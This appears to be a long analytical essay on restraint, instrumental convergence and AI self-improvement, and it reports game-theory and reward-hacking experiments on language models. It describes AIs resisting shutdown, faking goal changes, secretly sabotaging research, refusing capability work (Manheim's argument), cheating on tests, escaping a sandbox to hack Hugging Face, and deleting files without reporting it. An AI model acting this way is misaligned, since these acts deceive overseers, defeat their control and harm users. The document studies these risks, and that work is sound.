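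Budolfson (2024) argues in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* that following morality can leave everyone worse off even when everybody is well informed and does what they ought to do. He imagines 1,000 people in separate booths, who each choose A or B. If all choose A, each gets 99 units of good. If all choose B, each gets 100. If the choices are mixed, those who chose A get 10 each and those who chose B lose 100,000 each. Budolfson thinks it is obvious to everyone that B is too risky, so each person can expect the others to choose A. Each is then morally required to choose A, so they all get 99 when they could have had 100.

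Suppose one of the 1,000 people cares equally about everybody. If the other 999 all choose B, the total is about 100 million units higher if she chooses B too, because a single A would ruin all the others. If the others' choices are mixed, choosing B lowers the total by about 100,000, because she becomes one more person who loses. She should therefore choose B if there is more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the others will. But if they choose independently, each of them must be more than 99.3% likely to choose B for the chance to be that high, and the gain from everyone choosing B is only one extra unit each.

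Parfit argued that consequentialism can't be directly collectively self-defeating, because it gives everybody the same aims. If people achieve those aims as well as possible, they must be following the theory successfully. In Budolfson's example, people who all choose B are also following the theory, since any one of them would cause a disaster by switching to A. The theory therefore allows both outcomes and doesn't ensure that people reach the better one.

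In Budolfson's second version, everyone gets 101 if exactly one person chooses A. If all choose B, none of them has followed the theory, because each could have done more good by choosing A. Yet they are better off than if all had followed it by choosing A. Parfit can reply that in the best outcome, where only one person chooses A, everyone follows the theory. But people in separate booths have no way to agree on who should choose A.

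The rule "Choose B" would be worth following if everybody knew about it in advance and trusted the others to follow it. It would be disastrous for one person acting alone, even though everyone would do better if they all followed it. Budolfson concludes that asking "What if everyone did that?" can't settle what an individual should do.

### When the reason for a rule lapses

An agent that remembers why it adopted a rule can also tell when the reason no longer applies. If the woman's accuracy improves from 80% to 95%, she will make 5 mistakes per 100 cases by judging each one and 10 by following the rule, so she will serve her objective better by dropping it. Even before then, she may have reason to set the rule aside in particular cases. Suppose she is right 99% of the time about one kind of promise, and a tenth of these promises are worth breaking. When one of them looks worth breaking,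 it is about 92% of the time. If she keeps it out of respect for the rule, Smart's criticism applies to her.

Her judgment about when to drop the rule can be wrong too. If she thinks her accuracy is 95% when it is still 80%, she will expect her mistakes to fall from 10 to 5, but they will rise to 20. She could guard against this with a second rule, that she won't drop the first until someone else has checked her past judgments against the outcomes. But the second rule also exists only to correct her errors, so once she is good enough at judging her own reliability, she will have no reason to wait for that check.

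The need for trust can remain when these reasons no longer apply, since other people may rely on her promises however well she calculates. But that need gives her a reason to keep a particular promise only if breaking it, or being the sort of person who would break it, affects what others do.

If an agent forgot the reason for her rule, as in Parfit's story about the hypnotists, the rule would be more stable. She would no longer drop it when her judgment improved, or when she wrongly thought it had. But she would also keep it if it began to do harm.

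## Would a goal-directed AI limit its own power or rewrite its own goal?

An AI system that could edit its own code might be able to delete a rule, make itself more capable or replace its objective. Whether it would want to do so matters for *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers want. A small mistake in an AI's objective might end in disaster if the AI would make itself as powerful as it could. People would have more time to find the mistake if the AI had its own reasons to stay weak or to adopt a better goal.

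### Why almost any goal seems to favor power

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, gather resources and protect their goals unless somebody designed them not to. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called a version of this idea *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them with faster computers and more electricity, and none if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep running even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can have a good reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

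Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so an AI would not start caring about people just by getting smarter. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, applies this to self-repair, arguing that an AI that can change itself probably will, but will fix only what counts as a flaw under its current goals.

The same reasoning suggests that an AI would keep its goal. If a paperclip-making AI considers making thumbtacks instead, it will judge the switch by how many paperclips would result, and decide against it. Limiting the goal may not limit how many resources the AI seeks. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep recounting them until recounting has some downside for it, because each count makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded.

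This resembles the argument that extra options never hurt, since a more powerful AI has more options, and it has similar exceptions. Bostrom accepted that an agent may not want more intelligence if acquiring it takes too many resources, if the agent can rely on good advice instead, or if others would treat the agent worse for having it. Even an AI without rivals might avoid a technology that threatened its internal stability. But Bostrom thought that an agent with an open-ended goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value self-improvement very highly.

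### How much power would it seek?

Money would help David Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he uses this example to separate three claims: that power would help with most goals, that most intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He thinks the usual arguments don't establish the third claim, which fears of an AI takeover depend on.

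Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. A simplified case shows how a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues works. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with two places to stay. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes. Shutting down is best in two of them, and staying on is best in four. In general, the choice that keeps more options open is best for most ways of shuffling values among outcomes.

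Thorstad objects that a real agent has one set of values and doesn't act on shuffled versions of them. He also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has seven states and the room still has two, the best of the nine outcomes is in Dreamland in seven out of nine shuffles. By the same counting, most agents would walk into Dreamland, and designers would have an easy way to contain them. If a smart agent would see counting sheep as no better than being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

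His evidence from current models is less persuasive. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognize a terrible plan, but a model that says the right thing in conversation may still act differently during a long task. How much power an AI would seek depends on what else it values, and the theorems do not settle that.

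### Gans's paperclip maker

An AI that seeks as much power as possible may have trouble getting it. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models a "jungle" economy in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. A paperclip-making AI starts with no strength. If it can buy strength directly, and each additional unit brings in more than it costs, it keeps buying until it is stronger than everyone else and owns everything.

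Gans then makes two strong assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and gaining power requires an AI that specializes in it. The paperclip AI therefore has the same problem its human makers had. A power-seeking AI would have a different goal, would want more resources than the paperclip AI owns, and would be strong enough to take all of them. Suppose the paperclip AI can make 100 paperclips with its own resources. If it switches on the power-seeking AI, it will lose those resources and make none, so it leaves that AI off.

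A paperclip-making AI would still switch on an AI that researches better ways to make paperclips, because an AI without power can't seize anything. The research AI would have the same reason as the paperclip-making AI not to switch on a power-seeking AI. Since none of these AIs can take resources by force, they have to trade for them, and Gans concludes that people can't end up worse off.

The paperclip AI might try giving the power-seeking AI the goal of handing over whatever it gains. Gans answers that the power-seeking AI would then have to switch itself off when its job was done. If it saw any chance of being needed again, it would stay on and keep gathering power, using resources that could have gone into paperclips. This shows that the two AIs' interests could conflict, but not that the paperclip AI would end up with less than it started with.

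The assumption about specialists is a bigger weakness. AI companies have made their models more capable largely by training general systems, not by connecting narrow ones that each have their own goal. Gans admits he can't say whether an AI that rewrites itself could commit its later self to its original goal. If it could, it would have no reason to hold back, and a takeover would follow, as in his first model.

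### Why a successor might want something else

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, drops the assumption about specialists. He argues that an AI should fear any *successor* (a more capable system that it builds or becomes) for the same reasons people should fear a highly capable AI.

Suppose a paperclip AI's objective counts only the paperclips that the AI itself makes. If it copies that objective into a successor, the successor gets credit only for its own paperclips, and the two compete for metal. The AI could avoid this by having both systems share a single count, but it may not care about the count. During training, an AI can come to value something that tends to accompany the reward, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always fewer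 keys than chests in training. When the researchers later put the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

A paperclip AI might similarly have learned to value bending metal. If its successor discovers that casting is faster, the successor may come to value casting. The successor will make more paperclips, but the first AI will see it as a rival using up metal that could have been bent. The first AI can't simply copy its liking for bending into the successor, because training has spread its goals across billions of parameters that nobody can fully interpret. It could avoid retraining by making exact copies of itself, but if each copy wants to maximize the metal that *it* bends, the copies are rivals too.

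A person in Salib's position might reply that an AI could improve itself gradually, keep a backup, and check after each step that its goal hadn't changed. That seems easier than building a new mind from scratch, because a slightly altered version starts with nearly the same goal. But the check is only as good as the AI's understanding of its own goals, and a version whose goal had changed would not want to restore the backup.

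### Six orders and a plateau

According to Salib, an AI's behavior depends on the order in which three abilities emerge: recognizing that a successor could be dangerous, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities emerge | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
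| Recognize, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Improve, recognize, align | Improves, then pauses when it sees the risk | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognize | Improves without pausing | High |
| Align, recognize, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognize | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely, because easier abilities should come first. To recognize the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs expertise in machine learning. Alignment seems hardest, since there are probably many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with a particular goal. Human abilities fit this ranking, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the technology, and nobody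 has solved alignment.

An AI that learned early how to align its successors seems dangerous because it would have no reason to fear them. Salib replies that an AI would be likely to learn this early only if alignment were fairly easy, in which case people would probably solve it too.

He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a while near human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. People and AIs would then work on alignment with roughly equal ability, and people might solve it first. But people could also waste the opportunity by building more capable systems themselves.

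One AI's restraint achieves little if another improves itself anyway, so Salib also argues that AIs could resist improvement together. There might be only a few of them at first, and they might coordinate by reading each other's code, as programs do in Tennenholtz's program equilibrium. He suggests that they could even stop people from building more advanced AI by corrupting data, planting bugs or producing misleading results. Such secret sabotage might prevent a dangerous successor, but it would also mean that the AI's makers had already lost control of it.

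### How confident would the AI have to be?

An AI doesn't need to have solved alignment completely before building a successor looks worthwhile. Let *V* be the value it expects, by its own goal, if it builds nothing. Let *G* be the value if it builds a successor that shares its goal, and suppose it gets nothing if the successor has a different one. If *p* is the probability that the successor shares its goal, an AI that maximizes expected value will build it when *pG* > *V*, or

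*p* > *V*/*G*.

The numbers below are hypothetical.

| Situation | Value without a successor | Value with a loyal successor | Lowest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited goal, nearly achieved | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Open-ended goal | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Open-ended goal, but a replacement is coming | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

An AI that already has most of what it wants should be cautious about building a successor, while one with an open-ended goal may take the risk even if the successor will probably pursue something else. Salib's argument is therefore weakest for the paperclip maximizer, the kind of AI that instrumental convergence gives us most reason to fear. An AI that cared deeply about humanity's survival would have more reason to wait, since it would have more to lose.

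The bottom row also shows how racing weakens restraint. A statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If an AI in one of those companies expects a rival to build something more powerful regardless, or expects its own company to replace it, it has less to gain by waiting. Salib suggests that the situation may be less hopeless than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side might be content to hold back if it were sure the others would. Such assurance is hard to get, though AIs might manage it better than people do.

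Training would also tend to remove cautious AIs if developers kept the systems that do the most useful research and retrained those that hesitate. The remaining AIs might include some that are too optimistic about their ability to align a successor. An argument about what a typical reasoning AI would do may therefore be a poor guide to what these AIs would do.

### Safe improvements and accumulating errors

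Some kinds of improvement might not endanger an AI's goal. It could run on faster chips, use better search tools, or make temporary copies that it deletes after each task. Salib replies that an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get faster hardware, which people would probably notice. He adds that a mind running much faster could develop different priorities. The point about factories seems weak if the AI can rent computers or make its software more efficient. Several modest improvements together might take it well past human ability before it had to risk changing its goal.

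Small changes to its own code could still add up to a large one. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, start from an earlier result that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself, because it will turn down any change that harms its current goal. They then consider an agent whose choices can be worse than the best available by up to a small amount *ε*. It values each reward at *γ* times what it would be worth one step sooner, and can earn at most 1 per step. By step *t*, the value it stands to lose from then on can be as large as

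*ε* / *γ*^(*t* − 1),

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − *γ*), which is everything it could have earned.

If *ε* is 0.01 and *γ* is 0.9, the possible loss starts at 0.01, grows to about 0.1 by step 23 and 1 by step 45, and reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67. Because the agent discounts future losses, a loss of 10 at step 67 counts for less than 0.01 today. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may therefore accept a modification that later causes the maximum loss.

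An agent that always picks the action it judges best, but has a slightly wrong goal or picture of the world, does not get steadily worse in this way. With the same numbers, it loses at most about 0.2 from an error of 0.01 in its goal, however long it runs. The exponential result is a worst case, and it assumes that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports a related warning from Anthropic that, when AIs build their successors, occasional misalignment could build up, becoming more common and harder to understand until people can no longer control the systems.

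An agent that understood this danger would have a reason to modify itself rarely, or to let someone else check each change. But the agents most at risk are the ones that make bad decisions, and they might also be wrong about whether to take these precautions.

### Has the plateau arrived?

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That share passed 90% in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Each engineer also contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

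Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company measures AI's share of research work as a whole, not only coding. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks from July, and Claude itself made the ratings, so the exact share is uncertain.

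Salib's ranking of the abilities has held up so far, since GPT-4 could explain why a successor might threaten an AI long before any model could do much AI research. But the plateau that should have followed has not appeared. Research may be progressing more slowly than the code figures suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic did not yet believe AI assistance had doubled the speed of its research. That still means AI was speeding the work up.

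The figures are a weak test of what an AI would choose, because people ordered the work. Salib predicted a plateau only if the AIs' preferences prevailed. Claude writes code for its successors because Anthropic assigns it that work, just as an engineer might work on a product that will make her own job obsolete. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, says that people still supply the goals and that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It may be getting better at such choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next research step than a human, once people had decided what the research was for. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

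A better test would give an AI a real choice about whether to start work on a successor, with no instruction or reward favoring either answer. The existing figures count against a stronger version of Salib's view, in which AIs would already be resisting hard enough to stall the companies that run them. Those companies also have strong reasons to keep ordering work on successors. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic makes AI self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it.

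### Should an AI refuse the work?

David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, argues that AIs should refuse to help build more capable systems unless the work is mainly about safety. He addresses the argument partly to future AIs that may read it. He points out that a model that helps build the next one isn't improving itself, although people call the process self-improvement. Its company will probably discard it once the replacement is ready. The company will also try to give the replacement goals that suit the company, and may fail. Either way, the older model has little reason to expect its own goals to survive. The companies that move fastest are likely to take the least care over the replacement's goals.

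An AI might not mind being replaced, and might even welcome a future in which people have lost control. Manheim replies that people could lose control without any particular AI gaining it. The result might be endless competition for resources that is nearly as bad for AIs as for people.

Manheim's argument depends on what the AI values. An AI that mostly wants to help its makers, and trusts their judgment about the next model, has much less reason to refuse. A single refusal also changes little if another model will do the job. Manheim concedes that companies can retrain or punish a model that refuses, so his argument may have no practical effect. Open refusal does have one advantage over the sabotage that Salib imagines, because the AI's makers know about it and can decide what to do, whereas secretly bad work leaves them believing that their research is sound.

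### When would an AI change its own goal?

An AI that declines to build a successor is protecting its goal. Sometimes, though, it could serve the goal better by giving part of it up. Bostrom lists four exceptions to goal preservation:

- Other agents can see the goal, and would treat the AI better if it were different.
- Other agents simply care what the AI's goal is, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
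- The AI has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of the goal takes up a lot of storage or processing and will hardly ever affect a decision.

Parfit's stranded driver is a human example of the first exception, because he would get home if he came to care about keeping his word. The owner who pays her manager for every sale uses the same method, but changes her manager's goals instead of her own.

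*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that cares only about paperclips. Its programmers discover that it has reached human-level intelligence, and they worry that it will one day turn them into paperclips. It could promise not to, but they know it would break the promise once they could no longer switch it off. So it rewrites its utility function, the number it tries to maximize, to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it includes what the rest of humanity wants, and makes its code easier to read so that people can check its objective.

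Suppose the AI would make 1,000 paperclips if left alone, but there is a 90% chance that the programmers will switch it off unless it reassures them. If it keeps its goal, it expects to make 100 paperclips. If it really changes its goal and they leave it on, it might make 500. Judged by paperclips alone, it should change its goal. Pretending to change would not be enough, because the programmers are inspecting its objective as well as its behavior.

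Miller and colleagues give three conditions for an AI to change its own goal. The AI must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe at least part of its goal. An AI already far more powerful than anyone else would fail the second condition and keep its goal.

Pretending to change would be better still for the AI if it could get away with it. If the programmers have probability *c* of catching it and switching it off, pretending is worth 1,000 × (1 − *c*) paperclips, which is more than 500 whenever *c* is below one half. In the story, the AI changes sincerely only because it would probably get caught. It might also change sincerely but hide a program that will later restore its old goal. Once changed, it would no longer want the old goal back, so Miller and colleagues expect such an AI to spend resources searching itself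 for traps its earlier self might have left.

A series of sincere changes can also leave an AI with a goal it would originally have hated. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each gives half its weight to the other's goal. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They may agree because the extra thumbtacks are worth more under their mixed goal than all the paperclips they would lose. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that it would never change again in a way that was worse by its original goal, but the thumbtack maximizer would then have had less reason to trust it.

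Fierce competition could push this further. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs that have equal technology and can barely survive. Each can attract slightly better allies by giving more weight to being a good ally and less to its original goals. Any AI that refuses does not survive, so the survivors keep almost nothing of their original goals. They might avoid this by agreeing to limit how far they change their goals, but each would be tempted to break the agreement where only a potential ally could see.

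By the time the paperclip AI in the story is powerful enough to do what its programmers feared, it no longer wants to. It has a reason to protect its new goal, just as it once had a reason to protect the old one. If it had become that powerful before anyone inspected it, it would never have had a reason to change its goal.

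## Do current AI systems hold back when restraint would serve their goal?

Researchers have tested language models in games where everyone loses if each player takes as much as possible. They have also checked whether models follow a rule when breaking it would earn a passing score. Some models hold back in these tests and others don't, and it is often hard to tell whether a model that holds back does so because it reasoned that restraint would serve its goal.

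### A shared lake

In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*, five copies of a language model share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to a limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake never recovers. The simulation lasts 12 months. (Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.)

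If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, and after a year each agent has caught 120 tons. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody catches any more. Even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back, because if the other four catch 10 tons each and it takes the remaining 60 at once, it gets half of the 120 tons it would have caught over the year.

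Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each version. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full year in 8 runs, compared with 7 for Claude 3 Opus and 6 for GPT-4 Turbo. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never kept it going for the full year, and some used it up in the first month of every run.

Those early collapses look more like poor foresight than greed, because an agent that cared only about its own catch would want to avoid them too. Piatti and colleagues also concluded that most models failed to consider how their catch would later affect the group. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. A prompt based on the moral question "What if everyone did that?" made the resource last significantly longer. But according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt also included the largest amount the agents could take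 without shrinking the resource, so it may have helped by sparing them a calculation rather than by making them more moral.

The restraint that did develop was fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined with instructions to maximize its own profit. The share of runs in which the resource lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 to 35. In one successful run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

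### Contributing to a common pot

Foresight helps in GovSim, but a one-round game has no later losses to foresee. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play such a game in groups of four. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them in a common pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, so contributing leaves it 50 points worse off whatever the others do. Yet everyone ends up with 200 points if all contribute and 100 if nobody does.

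Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The table shows how many times each model contributed in 100 trials.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96 (GPT-4o) | 20 (o1) |
| Google | 100 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2 (Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 23 (V3) | 0 (R1) |
| Anthropic | 99 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93 (extended thinking) |

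In all four model families, contribution rates were lower with reasoning. When the researchers made GPT-4o reason in 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. But Claude contributed almost as often with reasoning as without it, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely contributed even without it. How a company trains a model may affect its contribution rate as much as whether the model reasons.

The researchers never told the models to maximize their own points. In one trial, GPT-4o supplied its own objective when it planned its reasoning steps, the last of which was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest." Keeping the points is the right choice under that objective, because a selfish player has no reason for restraint in a single round.

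Li and Shirado also had groups play ten rounds without telling the players how many there would be. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. These figures seem to be how much more the group earned than if everyone had kept all their points, with a maximum of 4,000. In mixed groups, the o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players by keeping their own points and sharing in what the others gave. But groups with more o1 players earned less in total, and the GPT-4o players in them gave less as the rounds went on. If each o1 player was trying to earn points for itself, this is a case of what Parfit called direct collective self-defeat.

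Human groups often punish free riders. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models that option in a game with seven players and 15 rounds. Each player gets 20 tokens a round, and the researchers multiply contributions by 1.6 before dividing them equally among all players. A player who contributes one token therefore gets back only about 0.23 tokens.

Each round, players choose whether to join a group that allows sanctions. Members get 20 extra tokens and can spend one to fine another member three tokens or to give that member one. Joining is a mild form of commitment because it exposes a player to fines. A member gains about 15 tokens by contributing nothing instead of all 20, but loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token to punish it.

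Llama 3.3 70B, a non-reasoning model, almost always joined the sanctioning group. It contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people had contributed in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini joined 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens on average. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished more often.

The paper's title names reasoning as the cause, but its detailed results are more mixed. The researchers ran the reasoning model o3-mini at three levels of effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level to 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest. However, the highest level had only one run, while most of the other models had five.

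Both public goods studies used models from early 2025 or earlier, so these contribution rates are a poor guide to how current models would play.

### The same choice for different reasons

A model might contribute because it has calculated that contributing will earn it more, because it is imitating people, or because its developer trained it to cooperate. These often lead to the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, two players who give get 2 each, two who keep get 1 each, and a player who keeps gets 3 if the other gives. Suppose a model plays ten rounds with a partner who gives until the model keeps, and who keeps in every round after that. The model earns 20 by always giving and 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 by always keeping. A selfish model that compares these totals will give, just like one trained to be generous.

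If the selfish model knows which round is the last, it will give for nine rounds and then keep, which earns 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. With a partner who always gave, it would keep in every round and earn 30. Li and Shirado hid the number of rounds because players who know that a game is ending tend to stop cooperating. This made cooperation easier to study, but it also meant that no player knew which round was the last, when a selfish model would have stood out by keeping.

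Models' explanations give some evidence of why they cooperate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found cooperative arguments much more often in the explanations of players that became more cooperative, while players that stopped contributing more often mentioned free riding or game theory. But Llama explained one contribution of 20 tokens as a way to maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff." Contributing raises the project's earnings, but the contributor gets back only 0.23 tokens for each one given, so its own payoff falls unless others reward it. Llama did mention possible rewards, but it may still have cooperated partly because it misjudged its own interest. A model that reasoned better might correct the mistake and stop cooperating.

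Instructions can also determine the result. GovSim's newcomer was greedy because the researchers told it to be. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's tests with readable code, one model wrote cooperative or deceptive programs depending on its instructions. A short game with an assigned objective is therefore weak evidence about what a model would aim for over months of work.

### When a teammate breaks the rule

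In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on whether cheating spreads through teams of language models that write code. Agents get a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code always fails. They are told not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if the task is impossible. An agent can therefore pass the test only by cheating, which is a form of reward hacking.

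The first 14 experiments all used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' code, which marked a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even with no teammate's work to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that passing code would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this.

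Agents that see an accepted cheat may take it as permission to cheat, or they may simply learn from it how to pass, and there is evidence for both. When a line was added to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission matters. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the code still showed other agents a way to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated.

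This differs from the conditional cooperation of Gauthier's constrained maximizer, who stops cooperating with cheats because they would otherwise exploit her. A teammate's cheating doesn't leave an agent that reports a faulty test any worse off, so it gives that agent no comparable reason to cheat too.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, another 64 always submitted honest code, and the record marked nothing as accepted. On one programming problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was only 12% after three rounds when the honest agents warned the others about the faulty test. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, no agent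 copied the planted cheat in 3,055 submissions, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record marked a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

The effect carried over to new problems, though perhaps only within a conversation. Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, respectively. The experiments never retrained the models, and this result gives little sign of a lasting change in their aims.

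Other models responded differently. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. The increase for gpt-5.6-terra was smaller, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

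Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents have also cheated together without anyone planting a cheat. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) calls the attack a prominent example of reward hacking. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

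### How often do current models cheat?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal describes one scenario in which a user asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines rates from the tracker with others that InternetUA and Faisal report.

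| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is far too large for that. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

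CyberScoop reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that researchers there suspect training methods instead. Fewer than half of the models admitted that breaking the rules was wrong when a user challenged them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. Gray Swan's results also suggest that training matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5.

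These rates measure whether models follow rules, not whether they would share a lake or contribute to a common pot. They also don't show why a model follows the rules. One model might rarely cheat because it shares the user's goal, which a fake pass doesn't serve. Another might aim for the pass but have learned that cheating usually gets caught. Both could score 0.8% on Gray Swan's test, but only the second would have a reason to cheat more once it became better at hiding its cheating.

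## Which reasons for restraint survive as an agent grows more capable?

An agent that learns to hide its cheating can lose one reason for restraint. Other reasons come from weaknesses such as inaccurate calculation, poor self-control or dependence on people who can refuse to help. An agent can outgrow some of these weaknesses but not others, so it need not lose all its reasons for restraint at once.

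### Better judgment and self-control

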